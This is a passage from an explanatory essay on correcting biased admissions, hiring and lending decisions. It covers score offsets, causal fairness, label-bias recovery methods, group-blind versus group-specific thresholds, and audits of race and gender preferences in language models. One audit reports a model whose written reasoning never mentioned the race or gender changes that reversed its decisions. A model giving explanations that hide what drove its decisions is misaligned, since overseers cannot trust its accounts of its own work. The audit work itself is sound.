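| 8 | 210 | 18 | 131 | 61 |

The 8-point offset matches the average loss exactly, yet it admits 228 people instead of 159. An offset of 4.8 gets the total about right, but nearly all the extra places go to people who had lost nothing. It admits only about 6 of the 77 people who deserved a place but had missed out. The decisions are therefore less accurate than one would expect from the correct average. Whether they wrong the individuals is a separate moral question.

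An offset can still work well when the premise is only roughly true, as long as most people's losses are close to the average. If half the applicants lost 6 points and the other half lost 10, the university would wrongly reject 120 people without a correction. Adding 8 points to each of their scores would leave about 22 wrongful rejections and 27 wrongful admissions, fewer than half as many errors.

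Defenders of corrections can also use better evidence about individuals. The transplant network worked out each patient's lost waiting time from old laboratory results. A university might know who had coaching, which school each applicant attended or who marked each script. With enough such information, it could restore the 16 points to the applicants who lost them.

But the data may not show how uneven the losses are. Silva points out that even an experiment may not distinguish a fixed loss from one that varies from person to person.

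It helps a little to put bounds on the share of women who fail because of their sex. Suppose 20% of women pass a test, and 30% of all women would pass if they were men. At least 10% of women must then have failed because of their sex, since otherwise the two rates could not differ by 10 percentage points. The figure could be as high as 30% if none of the women who pass would have passed as men. If being a woman never helps anyone pass, the figure is exactly 10%.

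The statistician Philip Dawid has called such assumptions metaphysical. Silva takes the criticism seriously but thinks some questions require these assumptions, and quotes the advice in Kusner and colleagues' original paper to treat such models as provisional. More recent models that relax the assumption of a fixed loss, such as those in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, are more realistic, but they make a person's own loss harder to determine.

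### Whether causal fairness leads to better decisions

A university could get the causal model right and still dislike the results. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this for stakeholders who want to admit students likely to graduate and who either favour diversity or are neutral about it. These stakeholders may disagree about how much diversity is worth, but within each group they all prefer the applicants who are more likely to graduate. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if there is another policy that uses no more places and that every stakeholder prefers.

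Suppose a college has 100 places, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. Applicants with high test scores have an 80% chance of graduating, and those with low scores have a 40% chance. In the majority group, 60 applicants have high scores, compared with 30 in the underrepresented group.

A lottery would admit about 50 people from each group, and about 58 of the 100 students would graduate. The college could instead admit 51 people from the underrepresented group, including all 30 with high scores, and 49 high scorers from the majority. About 72 would then graduate and the class would be slightly more diverse, so a college that cared only about graduation and diversity would not choose the lottery.

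The affirmative-action standard can require such a lottery. Under the standard, the applicants with the best chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average for the people they might have been in the other group. That average can equal the maximum only if all of those people also have the maximum chance. If any score might have turned into any other score, the same reasoning applies to everyone, and all applicants must have the same chance. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' simulation of 100,000 applicants, everyone had the same chance both under the full standard and when they removed only the influence of race through opportunities and test scores.

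Their more general theorem covers several causal definitions of fairness. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that meets one of these definitions is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is a technical term here. The exceptions are like single points on a line, which a random draw would practically never hit. The theorem assumes that applicants' prospects vary smoothly, without many people having identical values.

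Roughly, the reason is that the definitions impose too many conditions at once. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that every efficient policy uses group-specific thresholds. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one threshold determines the other, so the university has only one free choice. If it uses that choice to equalise admission rates among people who would graduate, it will almost never also equalise the rates among people who would not.

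The efficient policies set cutoffs by group, as many group-conscious corrections do, so this result is not an argument for group-blind decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues reject using a causal definition of fairness to choose the cutoffs. They think the university should state how much it values diversity and graduation, then look for the policy with the best results.

*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) accepts the result and proposes a different measure of fairness, which many efficient policies can satisfy. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) also finds that causal fairness almost always reduces the usefulness of the decisions, though it cites other researchers who found the reduction negligible in practice.

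The theorem does not rule out some simple corrections. If race lowers the score of everyone in a group by the same amount, cutoffs that differ by that amount satisfy the affirmative-action standard without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect the effects of race to vary considerably between people. The objection is therefore weakest where one offset fits the whole group. The theorem also applies only when a definition must hold separately within at least two classes of applicants, such as those with high and low scores. A university that only wants the average effect of race to be zero has a single condition to meet, and the theorem does not rule out meeting it efficiently.

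The assumed preferences of the stakeholders can also be disputed. They exclude the view that applicants should not lose places because of past discrimination, even if fewer students graduate as a result. The theorem also does not show that the recorded outcome is fair. If a hostile campus makes Black students less likely to graduate, a policy that maximises graduation will penalise Black applicants for this.

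Anthis and Veitch reply with a proof that, under certain conditions, the best prediction that meets the affirmative-action standard is also the most accurate one in a population free of the bias that affected the training data. Their main condition is that group membership and the outcome are associated only because of how people came to be included in the data. In that case, the parts of the record that group membership affects contain no further information about the outcome.

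Nilforoshan and colleagues' example breaks this condition because race affects applicants' preparation, which affects whether they graduate. The two results are compatible. Cancelling the effect of race on scores can improve predictions when biased graders lower applicants' scores but not their ability. If bad schools lower both, a university that cancels the effect will admit some people who are less likely to graduate, and it needs a reason other than accuracy to do so.

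Anthis and Veitch's guarantee also does not cover label bias. They find no simple conditions under which the fair prediction is the most accurate when a prejudiced committee has changed some of the labels, because the result depends on how the committee changed them.

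## Whether the correction restores the right decisions

To test whether a correction for label bias restores the right decisions, researchers need both the biased labels and the correct ones. They usually take a dataset, treat its labels as correct, and add a known bias to the training records. They then train and correct a model on those records and score its decisions against unaltered labels.

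### Why the usual accuracy score misleads

Suppose 900 white and 300 Black applicants apply to a university. In each group, half have strong files and half have weak ones. Eighty percent of the applicants with strong files deserve a place, compared with 20% of those with weak files. The features that make a file strong differ between the groups, so the university can't learn from the white applicants' records alone. The admissions committee judges white applicants correctly but rejects half of the deserving Black applicants, whether their files are strong or weak.

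| Black applicants | Deserve a place | Committee admitted | Committee rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 with strong files | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 150 with weak files | 30 | 15 | 135 |

A model that receives race and tries to match these labels will reject every Black applicant, because the committee rejected most of those with strong files too. The best decisions would admit everyone with a strong file. Suppose a correction achieves this:

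| | Agreement with the committee | Agreement with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8% | 72.5% |
| Correction | 76.3% | 80.0% |

Scored against the committee's labels, the correction seems to cost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. It really adds 7.5.

Tests on standard datasets usually measure accuracy only against the recorded labels, which may themselves be biased. When Jiang and Nachum used their method to equalise selection rates, the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5% on census income data and from 11.6% to 30.1% on data about crime in American communities. The income labels record what people earned, so the first increase is probably a real loss of accuracy if the aim is to predict income. Recorded crime depends partly on where the police look, so nobody can say how much of the second increase is real without correct labels.

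### When a fairness condition is enough

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness condition can lead a learning program to the best decisions even if nobody knows how biased the committee was. The condition is Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to select the same share of the people with favourable labels in each group. The program checks the condition against the biased labels because it has no others.

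In the example, admitting everyone with a strong file meets the condition. It selects 80% of the applicants the committee admitted from each group, 360 of 450 white applicants and 60 of 75 Black applicants. The percentages match because the committee rejected the same share of deserving Black applicants among the strong files as among the weak ones. Rejecting every Black applicant selects none of the 75, so it meets the condition only if the model also rejects every white applicant. Rejecting everyone would contradict the committee's decision on 525 applicants, while admitting the strong files contradicts it on 285, so the program admits everyone with a strong file.

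Blum and Stangl's model also covers missing records. The disadvantaged group makes up a share *r* of the population, and even the best classifier is wrong about a share η of people in each group. The data keep each of the disadvantaged group's favourable records with probability β₊ and each unfavourable one with probability β₋. The committee then changes a share ν of the remaining favourable labels to unfavourable ones. The program recovers the best classifier if

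(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality means that the best classifier fits the biased labels better than rejecting everyone does, and the second means that it fits them better than admitting everyone does. In the example, r is 0.25, η is 0.2, ν is 0.5 and no records are missing, so the left-hand sides are 0.40 and 0.65. Both inequalities hold for any amount of bias if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people.

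These corrections can fail when the group is larger and the bias is severe. Suppose 600 white and 600 Black people applied, and the committee rejected 90% of the deserving Black applicants. Admitting everyone with a strong file would contradict 402 of the committee's decisions, while rejecting all 1,200 applicants would contradict only 330. The program would therefore reject everyone, which treats the two groups equally but is useless for selecting applicants.

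In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They extend the result to cases where the best classifier is more reliable for some people than for others, and to other kinds of data, provided that the best classifier is itself fair and robust.

The method needs no estimate of the committee's prejudice, but it relies heavily on Blum and Stangl's assumption that equal shares of both groups deserve selection. If only 30% of the Black applicants had strong files, the best decisions would select 63% of the deserving Black applicants and 80% of the deserving white ones, and the fairness condition would rule those decisions out.

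Other fairness conditions recover the best decisions less often. Equalized odds also requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people with unfavourable labels. It fails under label bias because wrongly rejected applicants have the same label as undeserving ones. In the example, the best decisions admit 40% of the Black applicants whom the committee rejected and 20% of the white applicants it rejected, which violates equalized odds.

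Demographic parity fails when favourable records are missing. Blum and Stangl give a case in which half of each group deserves selection and the best classifier makes no mistakes, but half of the disadvantaged group's favourable records are missing. Only a third of that group's remaining records belong to deserving people, so selecting equal shares of both groups means either selecting some undeserving people from the disadvantaged group or turning away some deserving people from the other. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity for label bias, but this seems too strong. Changing an applicant's label does not change the applicant's file, so in the university example the best decisions still select half of each group, and requiring equal selection rates leads to those decisions just as equal opportunity does. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which demographic parity works.

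### Weighting the records

The university could also give some records more weight, as in Kamiran and Calders' reweighing. Blum and Stangl choose the weight that gives Black applicants the same balance of admissions and rejections as white applicants. The committee admitted 75 Black applicants and rejected 225, so each admission counts three times. The strong files then count as 180 admissions and 90 rejections, and the weak ones as 45 admissions and 135 rejections, so the model makes the best decisions.

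This method can miss two biases whose effects on the admission rate cancel out. Suppose 800 people from the disadvantaged group apply, and 200 of them deserve a place and can be clearly identified from their files. Two-thirds of the undeserving applicants' records go missing, and the committee rejects half of the deserving applicants. The data then contain 100 admissions and 300 rejections. The admission rate is 25%, the same as an unbiased committee's would have been with all the records, so if the other group's rate is also 25%, the weights stay at 1. But half of the deserving applicants have the wrong label, so admitting them all fits the data no better than rejecting them all. The equal-opportunity condition still recovers the right decisions in this case.

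Jiang and Nachum derive their weights from a different model of prejudice. They assume that the biased labels are as close to the correct ones as a given amount of bias allows, with closeness defined by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. If the bias concerns selection rates, it multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Suppose the factor is one half. An applicant with a 60% chance of deserving a place has odds of 1.5, which the bias reduces to 0.75, or a 43% chance of admission. Counting favourable labels twice as heavily as unfavourable ones brings the odds back to 1.5.

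They prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the correct labels, except that some kinds of files may count for more than before. To find the weights, the program trains a model, measures the remaining gap between the groups, adjusts the weights and trains again.

The committee in the example does not fit this model. It turns an 80% chance into 40% and a 20% chance into 10%. This divides the odds by 6 in the first case and by 2.25 in the second, so no single weight can undo both. With a weight of 3, the model's estimates are 67% and 25%. These estimates give the right decisions at a cutoff of 50%, but at a cutoff of 70% the university would again reject all the Black applicants with strong files.

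Jiang and Nachum tested their method against the correct labels for images of handwritten digits. They relabeled 20% of the training images as "2", whatever the images showed, and then pushed the model to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true share.

| Training | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.2% |
| Biased labels, adjusting the finished model | 89.8% |
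| Biased labels, penalty during training | 94.1% |
| Biased labels, reweighting | 96.2% |
| Correct labels | 97.9% |

Reweighting repaired more than four-fifths of the damage. But the researchers knew the true share of 2s, and a university does not know what share of each group a fair committee would have admitted.

### Tests on deliberately biased records

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, applied Blum and Stangl's kinds of bias to four standard datasets (income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit) and one simulated dataset. They varied the shares of the disadvantaged group's favourable and unfavourable records that they kept, each from 10% to 100%, in 100 combinations. Separately, they changed between 0% and 90% of the group's favourable labels. They trained common correction methods on each of the 110 versions and scored them on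 unaltered test data.

Many correction methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, while logistic regression with no correction stayed fairly stable and was often fairer. Three methods still performed well: Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's method, and exponentiated gradient, which combines several models and chooses between them at random. A version of exponentiated gradient without the randomness was very unstable.

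The test labels were unaltered but not necessarily unbiased. If the reoffending data reflect biased policing, the scores reward methods for restoring that bias.

Sharma and colleagues also prove a guarantee for reweighing when records are missing, but it is too loose to be much use in practice. Even with unlimited data and equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable records in both groups, it only limits the expected error to 16 times the lowest possible. If the best classifier is wrong about 5% of people, the reweighted one could be wrong about 80% under this guarantee.

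In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues present a newer method, in which the designer describes the bias in a short program, stating for example that the committee rejects half of the deserving Black applicants. During training, the model estimates each applicant's chance of deserving a place, and the program converts this into the chance that the committee admitted them. Training compares only the chance of admission with the records. If the committee admitted 40% of the Black applicants with strong files, the model fits the records best by estimating that 80% of them deserve a place, because half of 80% is 40%. After training, the designer can use the model without the program.

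On simulated data about 10,000 people, this method came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the correct labels. When the two groups really differed, it removed only the part of the gap between them that came from bias, whereas the rival methods removed the whole gap.

Adriaensen and colleagues also used a dataset in which the bias came from people. It has records of 856 students and whether they passed an exam. Other researchers had primed annotators to be biased against boys, then asked them to predict from the records who would pass. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on these predictions and scored them against the real results, using a measure that combines the share of passing students that the model identifies with the share of its predicted passes that are correct. Their method beat relabelling, withholding gender and equalising selection rates, though it did not match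 a model trained on the real results. When scored against the annotators' predictions, the rival methods appeared better.

The comparison favours ProbLog4Fairness in one respect, because Adriaensen and colleagues worked out the annotators' error rates from the real results and gave them only to their own method. More detail about the bias did not always help. A simpler program that assumed annotators never wrongly predicted a pass scored higher than the full one, possibly because only 149 students had failed, too few for a good estimate of that kind of error.

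Real labels can also contain several biases at once. In photographs of celebrities, mistakes about whether a person's mouth was slightly open were related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones and whether the picture was blurry. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for any one. A university that corrects only for race may leave other errors in its labels.

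### Biased measurements and real disadvantages

In all these cases, the committee's or annotators' labels were wrong. The situation is different when the labels are right but the features are biased, or when disadvantage has changed people's actual skills. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reprints simulations from 2023 that separate these two situations. In both simulations, one group has lower test scores. In the first, its members are as skilled as everyone else, but the test understates their skills. In the second, worse opportunities have left them less skilled, and their later results are worse too.

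When the test was biased, a model that received group membership lost only a little accuracy and treated the groups about equally, since it could learn to add back the missing points. Withholding group membership lowered accuracy further and created gaps between the groups on every fairness measure.

When the skills themselves differed, withholding group membership made no difference, because the scores already reflected the disadvantage. Equalising selection rates closed the gap in those rates but reduced accuracy, especially when the disadvantage was large. It also widened other gaps, including the difference between groups in how often selected applicants succeeded. The loss of accuracy is real, because the simulation scores decisions against applicants' true results.

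Adriaensen and colleagues also simulated historical disadvantage, and they found their correction accurate when they scored it against the results people would have had without that disadvantage. A university should use Baumann's labels if it wants to know who will graduate and Adriaensen's if it wants to know who would have graduated with equal opportunities, a choice that experiments can't settle.

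In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues predicted college grades for a national sample of American students and simulated admissions based on the predictions. Including race as an input made the predictions more accurate and increased the share of Black students admitted.

The same application can mean different things in different groups, so a group-blind model ranks some Black applicants in the wrong order. Suppose test scores and teachers' letters predict white students' grades equally well, but letters don't predict Black students' grades at all. Most of the records come from white students, so a group-blind model gives the two features roughly equal weight for everyone. A Black applicant with 80 on the test and 60 for the letter then scores 70 and ranks below another Black applicant with 66 and 84, who scores 75. A model with access to race can ignore Black applicants'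 letters and rank the first applicant higher. If Black applicants also tend to get lower letter scores, ignoring the letters raises their scores on average, and more of them get in.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a university wanting more Black students should still use the most accurate predictor, which takes race into account, and then set a different cutoff for each group. Their evidence depends on grades being a fair measure and covers only people who went to college.

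Baumann's simulations of biased labels seem at first to contradict Blum and Stangl. In the simulations, a bank is more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so its records understate how creditworthy women are. Equal opportunity failed to correct this. Equalising selection rates worked. Withholding gender also worked, because no other feature in the simulation revealed it.

The two cases differ in whose labels are wrong. Blum and Stangl's committee rejects deserving applicants at random. Baumann's bank in effect subtracts a fixed amount from every woman's score, so only women who narrowly deserved a favourable label lose it. The women who keep theirs are the most clearly deserving, and a good classifier will approve nearly all of them. Among applicants with favourable labels, women then seem to be approved too often compared with men, so an equal-opportunity correction would approve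 fewer women. A designer who doesn't know which applicants the prejudice affected can't tell which condition to use.

Outside such experiments, correct labels are rare, and auditors often have only selection rates. In a hiring audit from August 2026, correcting the flagged decisions raised the ratio between the sexes' selection rates from 0.078 to 0.449 on one dataset. The increase is large, but the new ratio is still well below 0.80, a common American benchmark. Auditors cannot tell from the ratio whether the people who gained from the correction were the ones whom bias had excluded, or what the ratio would have been without bias.

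### When the assumed bias is wrong

A correction based on an estimate of the bias can be too small or too large. In the earlier example, 159 of the 1,000 Black applicants would reach the cutoff of 80 without bias. Suppose now that prejudice lowers every mark by 8 points.

| Points added | Admitted | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 123 | 0 |
| 6 | 115 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 159 | 0 | 0 |
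| 10 | 212 | 0 | 53 |
| 12 | 274 | 0 | 116 |

If the estimate is 2 points too high or too low, the correction still removes more than half of the errors. Adding 12 points causes almost as many errors as adding none, though they affect different people. If places are limited, each wrongful admission also takes a place from another applicant.

The tolerance for error depends on how many applicants are close to the cutoff. In the example with strong and weak files, nobody is close to it. The committee rejects 50% of deserving Black applicants, but with a cutoff of 50%, the model would still make the right decisions if its designer assumed any rate between about 20% and 80%. If the designer assumed a lower rate, the model would reject all the Black applicants, and if the designer assumed a higher one, it would admit them all.

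Adriaensen and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the true rate was 30%. When they assumed 30%, the model was most accurate and the gap between groups was closest to the real one. Small errors in either direction made little difference, but larger ones made the results worse.

They also found that the rate cannot be learned from the biased labels alone, because different combinations of bias and real differences fit the same records equally well. It has to come from outside knowledge or from a sample of people whose correct labels are known. They calculated that it takes a sample of 184 deserving applicants from one group to estimate within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, how often a committee rejects such applicants. By the same formula, getting within 5 points takes about 740. Someone has to establish, independently of the committee, that each applicant in the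 sample deserved a place.

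## Open and hidden use of group membership compared

After deciding how large a correction to make, a designer has to choose how to apply it. Group-specific thresholds openly use each new applicant's group, whereas relabelling and reweighing produce a model that does not take group as an input and applies the correction through the other features.

### The case for a group-blind model

A group-blind model gives the same decision to any two applicants with the same file, so it meets the equal-opportunity standard. It also works when an organisation doesn't know a new applicant's group or can't use the information. American mortgage lenders, for example, collect data on race for later analysis but aren't allowed to use it to decide on a loan, as Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. Some applicants may decline to state their race,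 and some may lie about it if their answer can earn extra points. Designers also tend to assume that a group-blind model is legally safer.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such models still treat groups differently but hide it. They start with the extreme case, in which the rest of a person's file reveals their group exactly. Let *x* be the rest of the file, *z* the group and *g* a function that computes the group from *x*. For any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) that uses the group, the rule *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)) makes the same decision about everyone without taking the group as an input. Lipton and colleagues think the second rule should be just as suspect as the first.

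Most files only partly reveal a person's group, so a group-blind correction helps people who resemble the disadvantaged group. It therefore helps some people outside the group and misses some of its members.

### Why ranking within groups is at least as accurate

Suppose a group-blind rule selects 30% of men and 20% of women. A second rule uses each person's file and sex to estimate *p*, the chance that the recorded label is favourable. It ranks men and women separately by *p* and takes the top 30% of men and the top 20% of women, so each group has its own threshold. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the estimates are exact, the second rule is at least as accurate as the first, and equally accurate only if both select the same people. This holds for any pair of selection rates.

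The proof works by swapping people. Selecting someone matches their label with probability *p*, and rejecting them matches it with probability 1 − *p*, so selecting them instead of rejecting them adds 2*p* − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. Both rules select the same number of women, so for every woman whom only the group-blind rule selects, there is another whom only the threshold rule selects. If the first has a *p* of 0.4 and the second 0.7, replacing the first with the second adds 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6 to the expected number of correct decisions. No swap can improve the threshold rule, because it already selects the women with the highest *p*.

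"Correct" here means in agreement with the recorded labels, which may be biased. This bias is sometimes harmless. If a committee rejected half of the deserving Black applicants at random, every Black applicant's recorded chance is half the true one. Their order stays the same, so ranking within the group still finds the most deserving people. But if the committee was harsher on Black applicants with certain names, the order is wrong too, and group-specific thresholds will preserve the mistake. The theorem also takes the selection rates as given, so it can't be used to decide how large the correction should be.

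The threshold rule uses group membership both to estimate *p* and to set the cutoff. Using it only for the estimate can hurt the disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than others. It predicts that adding race and gender to the company's risk model would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by more than 3 percentage points and raise it for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants by about 1 point. In Kleinberg and colleagues' college data, including race had the opposite effect. A lender that wants a correction therefore has to choose the cutoffs deliberately, regardless of how better estimates change approval rates.

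### Who gains and loses from a hidden correction

Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with 2,000 simulated job candidates, half of them women. The employer's past decisions depended only on work experience, and candidates with more than about ten years were usually hired. Men averaged 11 years and women averaged 5, so the employer hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which played no part in hiring.

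The researchers then trained a group-blind model with a method that limits the correlation between sex and the model's scores. The model hired women at a slightly higher rate than men, but it did so by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the employer would have hired, and it accepted long-haired men whose experience would not have been enough. With separate thresholds for women and men, the employer could have equalised the rates by hiring the most experienced applicants of each sex.

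A designer who has to equalise men's and women's selection rates with a group-blind model has a reason to add features such as hair length, which a sensible employer would not otherwise record. Any feature that reveals a person's sex makes the correction easier, even if it is irrelevant to the job.

The second test used real applications from about 9,000 people to a computer science master's programme at a large American university. Faculty reviewers had approved men and women at nearly the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues created a known bias by relabelling 25% of the approved women as rejected. They trained models on half of the records and tested them on the other half. The features revealed little about gender, since a classifier trained to predict it from them scored 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5.

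The group-blind correction newly rejected 43 people. Five were women whose files looked more like a typical man's. Many of the people it newly admitted were men whose files looked like women's.

Some of these changes may be improvements. The uncorrected model had learned from the altered labels to mark down anyone who resembled a female applicant, so raising the scores of men it had marked down for this reason partly undoes an error. The new rejections are harder to defend, because the false labels could only make the model's scores too low. They don't justify rejecting someone the model had accepted, unless places are limited.

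Without a correction, the women's selection rate was 71.4% of the men's. The group-blind method raised this ratio to 77.6%, and group-specific thresholds raised it only slightly more, to 78.3%, with the same accuracy. More importantly, 77.6% was the most the group-blind method could achieve, whereas thresholds could bring the ratio to almost 100% with a loss of less than one further percentage point of accuracy. Since the reviewers had treated men and women almost equally, a full correction should bring the ratio near 100%. The group-blind method closed only about a fifth of the gap. Lipton and colleagues don't state whether they measured accuracy against the altered labels or the original ones.

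They repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table shows the disadvantaged group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's. The thresholds in the last column give the same accuracy as the group-blind correction.

| Data | No correction | Group-blind correction | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31 | 29 | 52.9 |
| Bank marketing | 82 | 102 | 100.3 |
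| Credit card default | 88 | 85 | 100.0 |
| Employees leaving | 65 | 69 | 100.4 |
| Customers leaving | 49 | 84 | 100.2 |

The group-blind method did well on the bank marketing data and badly on most of the others. Some of the failures occurred because this method only approximates the condition it is meant to enforce. On census income data, Kamiran and Calders closed almost the whole gap between men and women with a different group-blind method. The theorem shows that no group-blind method can beat ideal thresholds, but the best ones may come much closer than these results suggest.

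### Neural networks that work out the group

In the hair-length example, one can see which feature stands in for sex. This is harder to see in a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of calculation before it reaches a decision. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) looked inside such networks in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* They trained networks on photographs of celebrities to recognise one attribute, such as smiling, while enforcing demographic parity with respect to another, such as sex. They trained 12 networks for each of 72 pairs of attributes, enforcing parity more strongly each time.

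They then trained a simple classifier to recover the protected attribute from the network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 cases, this tended to become easier as they enforced parity more strongly. When the task was to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive", the classifier's accuracy at recovering sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

To find out whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, *f* for the task and *g* for the person's sex, and combined them:

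F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

This is an open correction based on inferred sex, much like the group term in the admissions score. With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, it matched a parity-trained network's decisions about as closely as a copy of that network retrained from a different random starting point did. The researchers then replaced each person's *g* with the median value for the other sex. This changed up to 30% of the decisions, while retraining alone changed about 7%. For networks trained on relabelled data, the replacement changed up to 35%.

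The two outputs can also be merged into one, giving a network with the same structure as an ordinary one. Someone who inspected only the structure could not tell that the network contained a correction for sex.

The result may not carry over to job or loan applications, because a photograph usually reveals sex much more clearly than a CV does. Lohaus and colleagues limit their conclusion to some methods and some datasets. When enforcing parity had little effect on the decisions, they could not tell whether the network treated men and women differently. They also don't expect the same behaviour from methods that train a network to erase group information, although those methods typically lose more accuracy.

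### Group preferences that nobody planned

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also read a CV or a loan application and recommend a decision. The user doesn't set a group term or a threshold, but names, pronouns and colleges in the application can affect the model's answer. Auditors test for this by giving a model applications that differ only in such details.

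*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical candidates for real entry-level jobs, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, recommended white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

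Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. They stated each candidate's group instead of suggesting it with a name. The table compares the 20 models trained to follow instructions with human employers in earlier experiments. The figures show how much more or less often each group received a favourable response than otherwise identical candidates.

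| Candidates | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +4% | +13% |
| Black candidates | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled candidates | −41% | −6% |

The models' preference for women was worth about as much as an extra year of education. Much of it seems to come from post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and social norms. In ten pairs of models from before and after this stage, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. But before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications either, so part of the growth may reflect that they became more responsive to the file as a whole. In the one family of models with fully public training data, the data contained less material arguing for the equality of disabled people than for that of women or racial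 groups, which may help explain the difference in treatment.

Instructions not to discriminate don't reliably remove these preferences. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models to ignore race and gender, and this worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

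The models could also infer race from a candidate's college. They favoured CVs that mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over CVs that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. This preference would also help a white graduate of Howard and fail to help a Black graduate of Georgetown, much as the group-blind hiring model helped long-haired men and rejected short-haired women. The models' explanations did not reveal the preference. In one test, changing a candidate's race or gender reversed the decision on 63 CVs, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

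Other audits found different preferences:

- Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked six models to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". Most models favoured men. The share of recommendations that went to women ranged from 1.4% to 87.3%.
- Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the job advertisement. Across six small models, words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white.
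- *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found little or no average penalty for women or people with Arabic-sounding names in Gemini 2.0 Flash, but harsher treatment of minority candidates whose files were weak in other ways.
- *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting. Women scored higher overall, though the difference was not significant for one of the models.
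- *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found models that were up to three times as likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar a man would get.

Even audits of the same generation of models can produce different results. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 CVs from 0 to 100. Women scored higher than men with similar CVs, while Black men scored lower than white men. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men, but they asked it for a yes or no instead of a score.

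In lending, the best-documented bias is against Black applicants. In a mortgage study begun in 2024, Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real applications and created 6,000 versions by giving each one two races and three credit scores (described in slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants when the application stated their race, and 1.3 points less often when only a name suggested it. Seven other models showed similar patterns. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by 60%.

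In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found almost no gap in a newer model, Gemma 3. Across 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, it approved 27.3% of those with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. But the names still left a trace inside the model. When the researchers amplified this trace up to 40 times in the middle layers, the model refused nearly all the applications with white names that it had previously approved. Making the opposite change to refused applications with Black names had much less effect. The experiment shows that the trace can influence a decision, but not that it does so at its normal strength.

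Smaller lending audits add to the uncertainty. *MASCA* (2025) tested a credit-assessment system on 115 cases. Changing the applicant's gender altered 14 decisions, and Black applicants seemed more likely to be approved. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that giving models more information about a loan usually reduced racial gaps in the interest rates they recommended, whereas extra context created gaps in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

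### Why an unplanned preference is not a correction

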